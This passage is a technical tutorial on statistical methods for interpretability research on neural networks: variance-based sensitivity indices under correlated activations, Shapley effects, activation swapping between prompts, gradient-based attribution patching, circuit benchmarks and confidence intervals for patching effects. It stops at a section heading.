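Gates make modules vary independently, but most gated runs are very unlike ordinary ones. Calculating Sobol indices from activations that vary naturally from prompt to prompt avoids this problem. However, these activations are correlated, so the indices no longer divide up the output's variance.

### Why the shares stop adding up

Suppose the output is $Y = A + B$, where both modules have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $\rho$. The variance of the output is $1 + 1 + 2\rho$. The $2\rho$ term belongs to neither module alone, even though the two don't interact. If the activations follow a normal distribution, each module has a first-order index of $(1 + \rho)/2$ and a total index of $(1 - \rho)/2$.

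| Correlation | First-order index of each | Sum | Total index of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

At a correlation of 0.8, knowing A also tells us most of B, so both first-order indices count the shared part. The total indices leave it out, because A varies little once B is fixed. A total index can therefore fall below the first-order index, which is impossible for independent factors. At −0.8, the total index is far above the first-order index, which would normally indicate a strong interaction, but this network only adds two numbers. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that with correlated factors, the output no longer splits uniquely into single, pairwise and larger terms, so we can't read an index as a percentage of the variance.

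Networks are an extreme case because modules compute their activations from one another. If the factors include all of a module's inputs, fixing the other factors also fixes the module's activation, so its total index is exactly zero however much it influences the output. A's total index is also zero in the earlier network where module B exactly copies module A and the output is $2A$, because fixing B fixes A.

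### Shapley effects

The statistician Art Owen proposed a way around this in 2014, and Eunhye Song and colleagues published algorithms for it in 2016. Instead of splitting the output into terms, one measures how much of the variance each set of factors predicts. For a set $u$, that share is

$$v(u) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X_u])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The Shapley effect of a factor is its Shapley value for these shares, the average amount it adds over all orders:

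$$Sh_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\pi} \big[\, v(\text{factors before } i \text{ in } \pi, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{factors before } i \text{ in } \pi)\,\big]$$

Suppose the output equals A and does not depend on B, but A and B have a correlation of 0.8. If A is added first, it explains all of the output's variance and B adds nothing. If B is added first, it explains 0.64 of the output's variance, because it predicts that share of A's variance, and A adds the remaining 0.36. The Shapley effects are the averages over the two orders, 0.68 for A and 0.32 for B.

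Shapley effects are never negative and always sum to 1. When the factors are independent, they divide each interaction equally among its members, so they lie between the first-order and total indices. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) shows that they can fall outside that range when the factors are dependent. The table applies the paper's formulas to $Y = A + BC$, with normally distributed modules of variance 1 and a correlation of 0.7 between A and C.

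| Module | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.255 | 0.418 |
| B | 0 | 0.500 | 0.291 |
| C | 0.245 | 0.255 | 0.291 |

C's Shapley effect is larger than either of its Sobol indices because it includes a share of the interaction with B and a share of what C reveals about A.

In the copying example, B received 0.32 although the output doesn't depend on it. Statisticians call this "Shapley's joke". Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, propose a different division that avoids it. In the example, their method starts from the total indices, 0.36 for A and 0 for B, and shares out the remaining 0.64 in proportion to these, so A gets all of it. They prove that unused factors always score zero, but only if no factor is an exact function of the others. Inside a network, a module usually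 is an exact function of other modules, so the guarantee doesn't apply there.

Both measures are also hard to estimate for modules, because we have to know how the remaining activations vary when some are fixed, and each activation may be a vector of thousands of numbers.

### Intrinsic causal contributions

*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the variation each variable originates from the variation it passes on. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to neural networks and explains it with a relay race. If a runner receives the baton 5 seconds late and hands it over 7 seconds late, the runner's intrinsic contribution to the delay is 2 seconds.

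Formally, each variable $X_j$ is a function of its causes and of its own noise $U_j$. One can substitute these functions into each other until the output depends only on the noise terms. These are independent, so the variance divides cleanly again. Given a set $I$ of noise terms that are already known, the contribution of $X_j$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid U_I, U_j]) - \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid U_I])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

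This depends on $I$, so Janzing and colleagues average over all orders, as with Shapley values. Saha and colleagues also average over only orders in which causes come before their effects. That version takes less computation, and one can estimate it from ordinary data without knowing the noise terms. If the inputs are independent, averaging over all orders gives exactly the Shapley effects.

This measure's interventions randomise a variable's noise but keep its usual dependence on its causes, so they don't create unusual combinations of values. However, the researcher must know the causal graph of the inputs and assume that no hidden factor influences more than one input.

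Saha and colleagues tested the method on small networks trained on three datasets. They set the features with low scores to zero and measured how much the output changed, so a good ranking should give a small change. On data about cars' fuel consumption, the total change was 2.52, compared with 2.72 for the best of seven other methods. On data about criminal defendants, it was about 5.2 compared with 5.5, and on synthetic data the new method tied with most of the others. In the defendant data, recidivism ranked first when the averaging included only causal orders and second when it included all orders.

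These scores cover only input features, since Saha and colleagues merge the hidden layers into a single function. Extending the scores to internal modules would not help, because a module in an ordinary network has no noise of its own once the input is given. Everything it transmits comes from the input, so its intrinsic contribution is zero.

The measures therefore count different things, even for an output that simply copies A while B has a correlation of 0.8 with it:

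| Measure | A | B | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1 | 0.64 | Variance that the module predicts alone |
| Total index | 0.36 | 0 | Variance left once the other module is fixed |
| Shapley effect | 0.68 | 0.32 | Variance predicted, averaged over orders |
| Proportional marginal effect | 1 | 0 | Variance predicted, shared in proportion |
| Intrinsic contribution, if A causes B | 1 | 0 | Variation the module originates |
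| Intrinsic contribution, if B causes A | 0.36 | 0.64 | Variation the module originates |
| Total index with independent gates | 1 | 0 | Change when an experimenter resets the module |

### Swapping activations between prompts

In Interchange-Group Sobol Decomposition (IGSD), Guo and colleagues keep Jansen's formula for the total index but replace the gates with activations from other prompts. They score whole attention and MLP blocks (24 in GPT-2 small), intervene only at the last token, and use the logit difference as the output measure.

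1. Run every prompt unchanged. Record the logit difference and the total size of each layer's direct logit attributions.
2. Pick a prompt at random, and draw a donor from the ten prompts most similar to it on these measurements.
3. For each block, run the original prompt with the block's output replaced by its output on the donor. Call the resulting logit difference $Y_{swap}$.
4. For each block, run the original prompt with the block's output set to zero. Call the result $Y_{zero}$.
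5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many pairs, then calculate

$$ST_{swap} = \frac{E[(Y - Y_{swap})^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad ST_{zero} = \frac{E[(Y - Y_{zero})^2]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}, \qquad \delta = ST_{swap} - ST_{zero}$$

where $Y$ is the clean logit difference. The denominators use the variance of $Y$ across ordinary prompts, not across gated runs.

Guo and colleagues use the difference $\delta$ to classify each block. If $\delta$ is positive, wrong content does more damage than no content, and they call the block a content channel. If $\delta$ is negative, they call the block a substrate, meaning that the rest of the calculation needs it to be present but depends less on its content.

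### The bound and the warning

Because activations are dependent, the swap score isn't a true Sobol index. Guo and colleagues limit how far it can be from an ideal one, $ST^*$, which one would get by drawing every block's activation independently from its natural distribution:

$$|ST_{swap} - ST^*| \le \frac{16B\varepsilon_{int} + 3\varepsilon_{dep}}{v_0}$$

$B$ is the output's largest possible size, and $v_0$ is a lower bound on the output's variance in the ideal experiment. The error $\varepsilon_{int}$ measures how far a real swap is from a fresh draw of the block's activation, and $\varepsilon_{dep}$ measures how much the variance and the squared changes would differ if the blocks were independent.

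Closely matched donors can reduce $\varepsilon_{int}$ but not $\varepsilon_{dep}$. Even with a perfect swap, $\varepsilon_{dep}$ would have to be below a thirtieth of $v_0$ to guarantee that the score is within 0.1 of the ideal index. In the network $Y = A + B$ with a correlation of 0.8 between $A$ and $B$, making the modules independent lowers the variance from 3.6 to 2, so $\varepsilon_{dep}$ is at least 1.6. The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires $\varepsilon_{dep}$ to be at most $v_0/2 = 1$. In simulations of a network with two blocks, the bound held in all 16 settings that met its conditions, but those conditions are hard to check in a language model.

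An ideal index can't exceed 1, so Guo and colleagues treat any score above 1 as a warning and don't interpret the block. On GPT-2 small, 3 of 72 combinations of block and task scored above 1, all in the first layer. In one of them, a task of continuing repeated text, swapping the first MLP block on one prompt moved the right word from 1st to 3,408th among the predictions, which is a general breakdown rather than a change of content.

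Many errors do not trigger the warning, however. Suppose again that $Y = A + B$, that neither module reads the other, and that the donor is independent of the original prompt. The ideal index of A is 0.5 whatever the correlation between A and B. With a correlation of −0.8, the variance of the output is only 0.4, so A's swap score is 2.5 and triggers the warning. With a correlation of +0.8, the score is 0.28, which is too low by almost half but does not trigger the warning.

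### Results on factual recall

Guo and colleagues applied the method to factual recall, indirect object identification (IOI) and repeated text, with 500 pairs for each task. They used GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

On factual recall, the first MLP block of GPT-2 small had a swap score of 0.181 and a zero score of 0.078, a difference of 0.103 and a ratio of 2.31. Its swap score was the highest of the 24 blocks, and at least three times the second highest in each of three repetitions. Zero ablation ranked the block 9th, direct logit attribution 11th, and a gradient-based approximation only 13th. The swap score is an average, and it varied widely between kinds of fact, reaching 0.93 for one of 22 relations but 0.10 or less for half of them.

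The gap between the first MLP block's 1st and 9th places seems to come mainly from the averaging. Guo and colleagues ranked blocks by zero ablation using the signed average of the drop in the logit difference, so increases on some prompts cancelled decreases on others. The swap score prevents this by squaring the changes. When they scored mean ablation by squared changes as well, the first MLP block again came first, with 0.103 against 0.027 for the next block. Cancellation between prompts can't explain the 13th place under the gradient method, which took absolute values before averaging over prompts.

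Guo and colleagues also tested the ranking by keeping only the two blocks with the highest swap scores and setting the other 22 to zero at the last token. The model gave the right answer on 70.0% of prompts, compared with 91.2% when intact and 57.4% when they kept the top two blocks by zero ablation. Random pairs of blocks averaged 59.5%. The swap ranking therefore finds a useful pair, the first MLP block and the attention block in layer 9. But squared mean ablation ranks the same two blocks highest, so the advantage doesn't depend on swapping. The advantage over zero ablation also disappeared for larger sets. With four blocks, accuracy was 75.4% for the swap ranking and 78.0% for zero ablation.

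The first attention block had the highest swap score on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its difference was strongly negative, so the method's rule classifies the model's most important block as a substrate. The first MLP block was among the top three and had a positive difference.

### Donors that share a subject or a relation

A more informative experiment varies what the donor has in common with the original prompt. Each factual prompt has a subject, such as "Yahoo! Tech", and a relation, such as "is owned by". Guo and colleagues took 150 prompts about 47 subjects, each appearing with at least three relations, and formed 141 pairs of each kind.

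| Donor | First MLP block | Attention, layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Same subject, different relation | 0.172 | 0.014 |
| Same relation, different subject | 0.081 | Little change from 0.067 |

The first MLP block's swap score falls most when the donor has the same relation, which suggests that its output depends mainly on the relation. The attention block's score falls most when the donor has the same subject. This agrees with earlier work in which late attention retrieves facts about the subject. Guo and colleagues scored individual heads in the last three layers. Head 9.8, which earlier studies had linked to factual recall, ranked first.

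This comparison swaps block outputs between two prompts instead of zero-ablating them. Any constant part of a block's output is the same on both prompts and cancels in every swap, so the scores reflect only the parts that vary.

There are two reasons for caution about the MLP result. First, the block's input at the last token is little more than the last word and whatever the first attention block has added. Prompts with the same relation often end in the same word, so the apparent effect of the relation may largely be the effect of ending in "by" rather than "in". Second, the typical gap in clean output was 1.63 times as large for pairs with the same subject as for pairs with the same relation. This mismatch would exaggerate the MLP result, not make it conservative as Guo and colleagues argue, because donors with more similar outputs tend to produce smaller changes, which would lower the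 score for pairs with the same relation. The attention result holds despite the mismatch.

### What a positive difference means

The labels "content channel" and "substrate" depend on the sign of $\delta$, which one can work out exactly in a simple case. Suppose the output measure is a sum of contributions from different modules, that $a$ is the contribution of the module in question, and that an independent donor would contribute $a'$ instead. Then

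$$E[(a - a')^2] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(a), \qquad E[a^2] = \mathrm{Var}(a) + E[a]^2$$

$$\delta = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a) - E[a]^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

A positive difference therefore means only that the variance of the contribution exceeds its squared mean. If the mean is zero, the ratio of the two scores is 2, whatever the module does.

The table compares two modules, each of which makes its two possible contributions equally often. The variance of the output is 4.

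| Contribution | Mean | Variance | Swap score | Zero score | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | −0.375 | 0.4 |
| 1 or −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | +0.125 | 2 |

The rule classifies a module that contributes 3 or 1 as a substrate and one that contributes 1 or −1 as a content channel. The two modules carry the same information, since their contributions differ only by a constant of 2. If these were attention heads, one could move that constant to another head in the same layer. This would change the original head's label but not the network's output on any prompt.

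The proof Guo and colleagues give for their labels, Proposition 4, leads to the same formula. It splits a block's activation into a part that varies with the content, a constant part and some error terms. The "content mass" $C$ is the variance of the varying part's effect on the output, and the "substrate mass" $N$ is the mean squared effect of the constant part. Apart from the errors, the swap score is $C/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ and the zero score is $(C + N)/(2\mathrm{Var}(Y))$, so the sign of $\delta$ shows whether $C$ is larger than $N$. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't establish that a block with a large constant output has a different function from one without. In the simulation with no constant part, the swap and zero scores were 1.035 and 0.501, close to the expected ratio of 2. $C$ was larger than $N$ in all the simulated cases, so the simulations didn't test whether the method can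 identify a substrate.

The prompts' last words may also explain why the first MLP block's difference is positive on factual recall and negative, at −0.122, on IOI. Factual prompts end in various words, but the example IOI prompts all end in "to", so the block receives almost the same input at the last word each time and its output should vary little.

The measured scores don't fit the formulas well, however. Under Proposition 4, the ratio is $2C/(C + N)$, which can't exceed 2 unless the error terms matter. It was 2.31 for the first MLP block of GPT-2 small and 5.37 for that of Qwen. Mean ablation gives a further test. In the additive case its score is $\mathrm{Var}(a)/(2\mathrm{Var}(Y))$, exactly half the swap score and never more than the zero score. A repeated run on GPT-2 small gave these values:

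| Block | Swap score | Mean-ablation score | Zero score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP | 0.170 | 0.103 | 0.078 |
| Attention, layer 9 | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.009 |

For both blocks, setting the output to its mean did more damage than setting it to zero, so the output measure must respond nonlinearly to the block or respond differently on different prompts. This is plausible for the first MLP block, since much of its effect passed through late layers in the clamping experiment. The sign of $\delta$ in these models therefore depends on more than how the variance compares with the squared mean, but the theorem also no longer supports the labels. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that one can't observe the error terms in real data, and present the roles as evidence under their model.

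They used mean ablation to check that the labels don't depend on zero ablation. Subtracting the mean-ablation score from the swap score gives +0.067 for the MLP block and +0.011 for the attention block, the same signs as before. But in the additive case this difference is positive for any module whose contribution varies, so the check was very unlikely to fail.

A control with random noise casts further doubt on the labels. Replacing the first MLP block's output with Gaussian noise gave a score of 0.101, which is also higher than the 0.078 from replacing it with zeros. Noise has no content, so a score above the zero-replacement score doesn't show that a block carries content. The swap scored higher than the noise, at 0.181, which is better evidence that the donor's content matters. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the noise was as large as a typical swap.

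### What matching on the output does

Choosing donors with similar outputs is meant to keep the swapped activations realistic, but it can also hide influential modules. If $r$ is the correlation between a module's contribution on the original prompt and on the donor, the swap formula in the additive case becomes

$$E[(a - a')^2] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)\,(1 - r)$$

Suppose one module produces all the variation in the output. A donor with nearly the same output then has nearly the same activation in that module, so $r$ is close to 1 and the swap score is close to zero. A module with a mean of zero has a ratio of $2(1 - r)$, so it gets the label "substrate" when $r$ exceeds 0.5. In the additive case, matching with a positive $r$ can only lower the ratio, so the measured ratios above 2 are harder to explain.

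Proposition 4 rules out this problem by assuming that the content part averages zero among prompts with the same output and the same values of the other matching measurements. A module that makes the logit difference larger on some prompts than on others would normally violate this assumption, because its contribution would be higher on the prompts with high outputs.

Matching made little difference to the scores of the two blocks that Guo and colleagues checked. The first MLP block's swap score was 0.202 with random donors from the same task and 0.181 with matched donors. The attention block's scores were 0.048 and 0.044, and the differences correspond to an $r$ of about 0.1. Drawing donors from IOI prompts gave 0.196 for the MLP block and 0.083 for the attention block. Matching could matter more for blocks that account for more of the variation in the output, such as attention in layer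 9 on IOI, where $\delta$ was 0.446. For factual recall, the simplest remedy is to draw donors at random, since neither block's score came near 1 even then.

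## Screening many modules with gradient approximations

Patching every module exactly takes one pass per module for each pair of prompts. This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but not for every neuron of a large model. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Scoring connections exactly takes too many passes even in small models. According to Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, it takes two passes per connection per prompt, so scoring the 28,512 connections between GPT-2 small's heads on 100 prompts would take 5.7 million passes.

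Gradients give a rough estimate of every module's effect at once, so an experimenter can screen all the modules and then patch only the most promising ones to measure their effects exactly.

### Attribution patching

The gradient of the output measure with respect to an activation is a slope: the change in the output per unit change in the activation, for very small changes. One backward pass, the same calculation that training relies on, gives this slope for every module. Attribution patching assumes that the slope stays constant over the whole swap, so the noising effect is roughly

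$$Y(x, h(x)) - Y(x, h(x')) \approx \big(h(x) - h(x')\big) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial h}\bigg|_{h = h(x)}$$

The estimate takes two forward passes, which save the activations for both prompts, and one backward pass, however many modules there are.

The gradient estimate is exact if the output responds linearly to the module. Otherwise it can be far off. In the earlier example, the neuron is 3 for plural subjects and 1 for singular ones, and the output is its square. On a plural sentence the slope is 6, so the estimate is 2 × 6 = 12, while the exact effect is 8. On a singular sentence the slope is 2, so the estimate is −2 × 2 = −4, while the exact effect is −8. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of the estimate for each pair of prompts before averaging, so that positive and negative estimates don't cancel.

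### When the slope at the clean value is nearly zero

These errors matter little in a screen because the neuron would still get a high score. An error is worse when it gives a module with a large effect a score near zero.

Suppose an attention head can attend to only two positions. Its attention weight on the right name is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the difference between the scores of the two positions, and the output measure equals this weight. The weight is 0.998 on the clean prompt, where $s$ is 6, and 0.002 on the contrasting prompt, where $s$ is −6. Swapping $s$ therefore has an effect of 0.995. The clean weight is saturated, meaning that it is so close to its maximum that small changes in $s$ hardly affect it. The slope there is 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the effect is 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03, about 3% of the true effect.

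Integrated gradients repairs this by averaging the slope at $m$ evenly spaced points on the way from the contrasting value to the clean one:

$$\big(h(x) - h(x')\big) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\partial Y}{\partial h}\bigg|_{\text{point } i}$$

The last point is the clean value, so a single step is the same as attribution patching.

| Steps | Estimate in the example (exact effect: 0.995) |
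|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 |
| 2 | 1.515 |
| 5 | 0.984 |
| 10 | 0.994 |

The two-step estimate overshoots because one of its points falls exactly where the curve is steepest. A variant that takes less compute averages only the slopes at the two ends, but both ends are flat here, so the estimate is again 0.03.

Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so ten steps take about ten times as much gradient computation as one. The number of passes is independent of the number of modules only because all the modules share the same path. In the usual version, the experimenter gradually moves the whole input from the contrasting prompt to the clean one, which changes every activation. Moving one module at a time would converge on that module's exact noising effect, but would take more passes than patching it.

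When modules interact, integrated gradients along a shared path doesn't converge on the noising effect, however many steps one takes. Suppose the output is $y = ab$, with both modules at 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. Noising $a$ has an effect of 1 and denoising it has an effect of 0. Along the shared path, the slope with respect to $a$ equals $b$, which averages 0.5, so integrated gradients gives $a$ a score of 0.5. Plain attribution patching gives 1, the correct noising effect. Integrated gradients is still better than plain attribution patching for saturated modules.

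The formula also multiplies by the module's total change in activation, although the activation may change unevenly along the path. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka attribution* that the mathematically correct version, conductance, multiplies each slope by the change in activation during that step. They found that the two versions agree strongly in practice.

### Scoring connections

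Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), an earlier method for finding circuits, works backwards from the output and tests connections one by one, which takes a separate forward pass for each connection (*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, 2024). *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced edge attribution patching, which approximates the same kind of test. It multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient with respect to the receiver's input, then keeps the $k$ connections with the largest absolute values. The Mamba study chooses $k$ with a binary search for the smallest set of connections that reaches a target performance.

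The method fails completely when the output measure is KL divergence from the clean run. This divergence is zero at the clean run and can't be negative, so the clean run is a minimum, where the gradient is zero and every connection scores zero. The simplest solution is to use the logit difference instead. Integrated gradients also works, since only the last point on its path is the clean run.

Méloux and colleagues describe two integrated versions for connections. One interpolates between the two inputs, and the other interpolates directly between the saved activations. The Mamba study similarly applies every patch partially, increasing the degree at each step.

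### Two causes of missed modules

Kramár and colleagues identify saturation as one of two common reasons why attribution patching misses influential modules. They found many of these misses among the queries and keys of attention heads. To correct for saturation, they recompute the attention weights exactly after each swap and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example above, this gives a change in weight of 0.995 and a slope of 1, so the estimate is exact. Applying the correction to all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

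The other cause is cancellation between a module's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a module in the first layer adds 5 to the output measure directly, and layer 4 responds by subtracting 4.5, so the total effect is 0.5. If the gradient approximation puts layer 4's response at −5 instead of −4.5, the estimated total effect is 0 and the module looks irrelevant.

To catch such modules, Kramár and colleagues use GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer and blocks the gradient through a different layer each time. Blocking a layer's gradient is equivalent to clamping that layer at its clean output. In the example, blocking layer 4 gives an estimate of 5, and blocking any other layer gives 0. GradDrop adds up the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one, which gives 5/4 = 1.25. This overestimates the true effect of 0.5, but it is large enough for the module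 to be selected for exact patching.

The evidence that cancellation causes the misses is incomplete. In one experiment on neurons, two of the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between different indirect routes may be responsible.

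AtP\* is attribution patching with both corrections. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for single pairs of prompts. Over many pairs, the cancellation tends to occur on only some prompts, so GradDrop adds little. For many pairs, they recommend only the attention correction for parts of heads, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

### Agreement with exact patching

To test the estimates, Kramár and colleagues ran exact patching on modules in order of estimated effect, largest first, and counted the passes needed to find those with the largest true effects. They tested neurons and the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads in models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching found the important modules in fewer passes than patching in random order, in blocks or in random subsets. It was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of ordinary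 text, where the swap changes far more than one fact or name.

These tests compare rankings, not effect sizes, so they support using gradient scores to choose which modules to patch, but not reporting the scores as effects.

Gradient approximations probably match exact patching less well for large modules, because replacing a whole layer's output is a bigger change and the network is less likely to respond linearly. Arora and colleagues compared rankings of heads and MLP blocks from several methods. The rankings from the weaker gradient methods differed from those of exact patching and the other strong methods much more for MLP blocks than for heads. This fits the earlier result for factual recall, where a gradient approximation ranked GPT-2 small's first MLP block far lower than swapping its output did. A model has few MLP blocks, so one can patch them all exactly and use the gradient screen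 only for heads and neurons.

### Newer methods and the benchmark

Some newer methods keep the single backward pass but change how it computes gradients. GIM computes the gradient of the attention weights as if the scores were half as large, so that saturated weights respond more. In the two-position example, this change alone raises the estimate from 0.03 to 0.27, still far below 0.995. RelP treats attention weights as constants, so it omits any effect that passes through queries or keys, and would miss head 8.6's influence on the name movers' queries. Arora and colleagues also tested a variant of RelP that restores the route through queries and keys.

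Their own method, Matryoshka attribution, learns the ranking through training:

1. Give every module a score of zero.
2. Draw a pair of prompts and a random number $k$ of modules to keep.
3. Turn the scores into gates between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$, with higher scores giving wider gates.
4. Run the clean prompt with each module's output mixed with its contrasting value according to its gate, and measure how well the model keeps the clean answer.
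5. Adjust the scores by gradient descent, and repeat from step 2.

After one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are integrated gradients weighted toward the middle of the path. Later steps evaluate each module while the gates of unimportant modules are already closing. Ranking heads and MLP blocks took 500 backward passes per task, compared with 1,000 to 10,000 for ten-step integrated gradients.

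The standard comparison is the circuit localization track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB* (2025), which covers 12 combinations of model and task and has a public leaderboard and a private test set. Each method ranks the modules or connections. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones, replaces the rest with their contrasting values and calculates the fraction of the logit difference restored. The main score is the area under the curve of this fraction as the circuit grows from 0.1% to 100% of the network. In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that Matryoshka attribution ranked first with an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry.

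A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, which can happen when they leave out modules that push the output towards the wrong one. The score depends mostly on large circuits. As Arora and colleagues note, even a random ranking gets about 0.25, because the last circuit is the whole network.

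The benchmark's other score penalises a circuit for performing either better or worse than the full model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that a single untuned run of their JuntaLearner beat the published Matryoshka circuits on this score on the public test set. Which method leads therefore depends on whether outperforming the full model counts as success.

For screening, it matters more whether a few top-ranked modules are enough to keep the right answer. Arora and colleagues measured this with a score that gives small circuits more weight. On this score, Matryoshka attribution was better than integrated gradients for some types of module and slightly worse for others, so its advantage is much smaller than the leaderboard suggests.

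### Bounding the effects of rejected modules

Exact patching exposes modules that the screen ranked too high, but not those it ranked too low. Kramár and colleagues propose a test that limits how large the effects of the rejected modules could be:

1. Draw a random set of rejected modules, including each with a small probability $p$.
2. Patch the whole set at once and record the effect. Repeat this many times.
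3. For each module, subtract the average effect of the sets without it from the average effect of the sets with it.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the size of this difference. The largest limit among all the modules is the bound.

Suppose the sets with a certain neuron have an average effect of 0.30 and those without it 0.28, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. The difference is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.05, so the neuron's effect is below about 0.10 with 95% confidence.

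The test is efficient because every run provides information about every rejected module, but it relies on effects roughly adding up. If modules interact in pairs, the estimate for a module is off by $p$ times the sum of its interactions with all the others. A smaller $p$ reduces this error but puts each module in fewer sets.

### Screening in two stages

A simpler check is to patch a random sample of the rejected modules one at a time. The full procedure is:

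1. Fix the estimand and the smallest effect that would matter, before calculating any scores.
2. Calculate attribution scores for all the modules, with the attention correction for queries and keys. Use enough pairs of prompts, because gradient estimates add noise of their own.
3. Patch the top-ranked modules exactly, and report these effects instead of the gradient scores.
4. Patch a random sample of the rejected modules exactly, and count those whose effects reach the threshold.
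5. Scale this count up to all the rejected modules and calculate

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{estimated number missed}}{\text{number found} + \text{estimated number missed}}$$

For example, suppose a network has 10,000 neurons. The experimenter patches the top 200 and finds that 120 reach the threshold. In a random sample of 300 from the other 9,800, 3 reach it. Applying that 1% rate to all 9,800 gives about 98 missed neurons, so the miss rate is about 98/218, or 45%. The whole procedure takes 503 passes per pair of prompts, compared with 10,002 for patching every neuron.

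Even if a sample of 300 rejected neurons contained no important ones, up to 1% of all rejected neurons could still be important at 95% confidence, which would mean a miss rate of about 45%. With no misses in a sample of 3,000, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 8%. If the miss rate is too high, the experimenter can patch more of the ranking or repeat the screen with integrated gradients.

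The miss rate includes only modules that have an effect when patched alone. A dormant backup module has no such effect, so rejecting it would look correct unless the experimenter repeats both stages with the main modules ablated.

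## Putting confidence intervals on the estimates

Exact patching gives the correct effect for each pair of prompts, but the average over 500 pairs is an estimate of the average over the whole input distribution. A confidence interval gives a range for the distribution's average. If we repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true average.

### What an interval covers

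An interval covers only the sources of error that vary in the data. Most published intervals come from resampling prompts, so they measure how much the result depends on which prompts were sampled.

| Source of uncertainty | Does resampling prompts cover it? | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled inputs | Yes | Resample prompts or templates |
| Donors or gates | Only if each prompt has its own random draw | Repeat with new draws |
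| Approximation error | No | Patch a sample of modules exactly |
| Analyst's choices | No | Repeat with other reasonable choices and report the range |
| Training seed | No | Repeat on separately trained networks |

Prompt wording is a source of uncertainty that is easy to overlook. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied why language models give up correct answers when a user objects. Their earlier work used a single fixed sentence for each type of objection. On Llama-3.2-1B, emotional objections seemed more damaging than simple ones, with an odds ratio of 4.0. When they used five wordings of each type, the ratio was 0.86 and the difference was no longer significant. Adding more questions to the earlier study would have narrowed its confidence interval without revealing that the result depended on the wording.

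The analyst's choice of numerical precision can also affect the results. Aamir and Bin Adil ran the same model at 32-bit precision and in two 16-bit formats, and each 16-bit format changed more than one in ten of the labels given to the model's responses. They point out that this is larger than several of the effects they report.

A claim about an architecture, rather than one trained network, has to account for the training seed. Training the same architecture from another seed gives a different network, in which head 9.9 may do something else. An interval for GPT-2 small describes only that trained network, however many prompts it uses. Papers also use "seed" for the random draw of prompts and donors, and repeating an experiment on GPT-2 small with three of those seeds doesn't measure how results vary between trained networks.

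### Intervals for an average effect

The simplest interval starts from paired differences. For each prompt, one subtracts the patched output from the clean output on that same prompt, then calculates the mean $\bar{e}$ and standard deviation $s$ of these effects. With $n$ independent prompts,

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} = \bar{e} \pm 1.96 \, SE$$

where $SE$ is the standard error. Suppose 500 effects have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 0.089, so the interval is 0.22 to 0.58.

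Pairing removes the differences between prompts that have nothing to do with the module. Suppose the logit difference has a standard deviation of 3 across prompts in both the clean and patched runs. Treating the runs as two unrelated groups would give an interval of 0.03 to 0.77, about twice as wide as the paired interval.

The standard deviation of 2 describes how much the effect varies from prompt to prompt, and it would stay near 2 with any number of prompts. The standard error describes how far the measured average is likely to be from the true one, and four times as many prompts would halve it. The average effect in this example is clearly positive, but if the effects follow a normal distribution, 42% of prompts have a negative effect, which the interval alone would not show.

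Choosing donors at random adds to the spread of the estimates. Suppose their variance is 4, with 3 coming from differences between prompts and 1 from the choice of donor. Using ten donors per prompt instead of one would narrow the interval by only 12%, while using the same number of patched runs to test ten times as many prompts, with one donor each, would narrow it by 68%.

### Prompts that share a template

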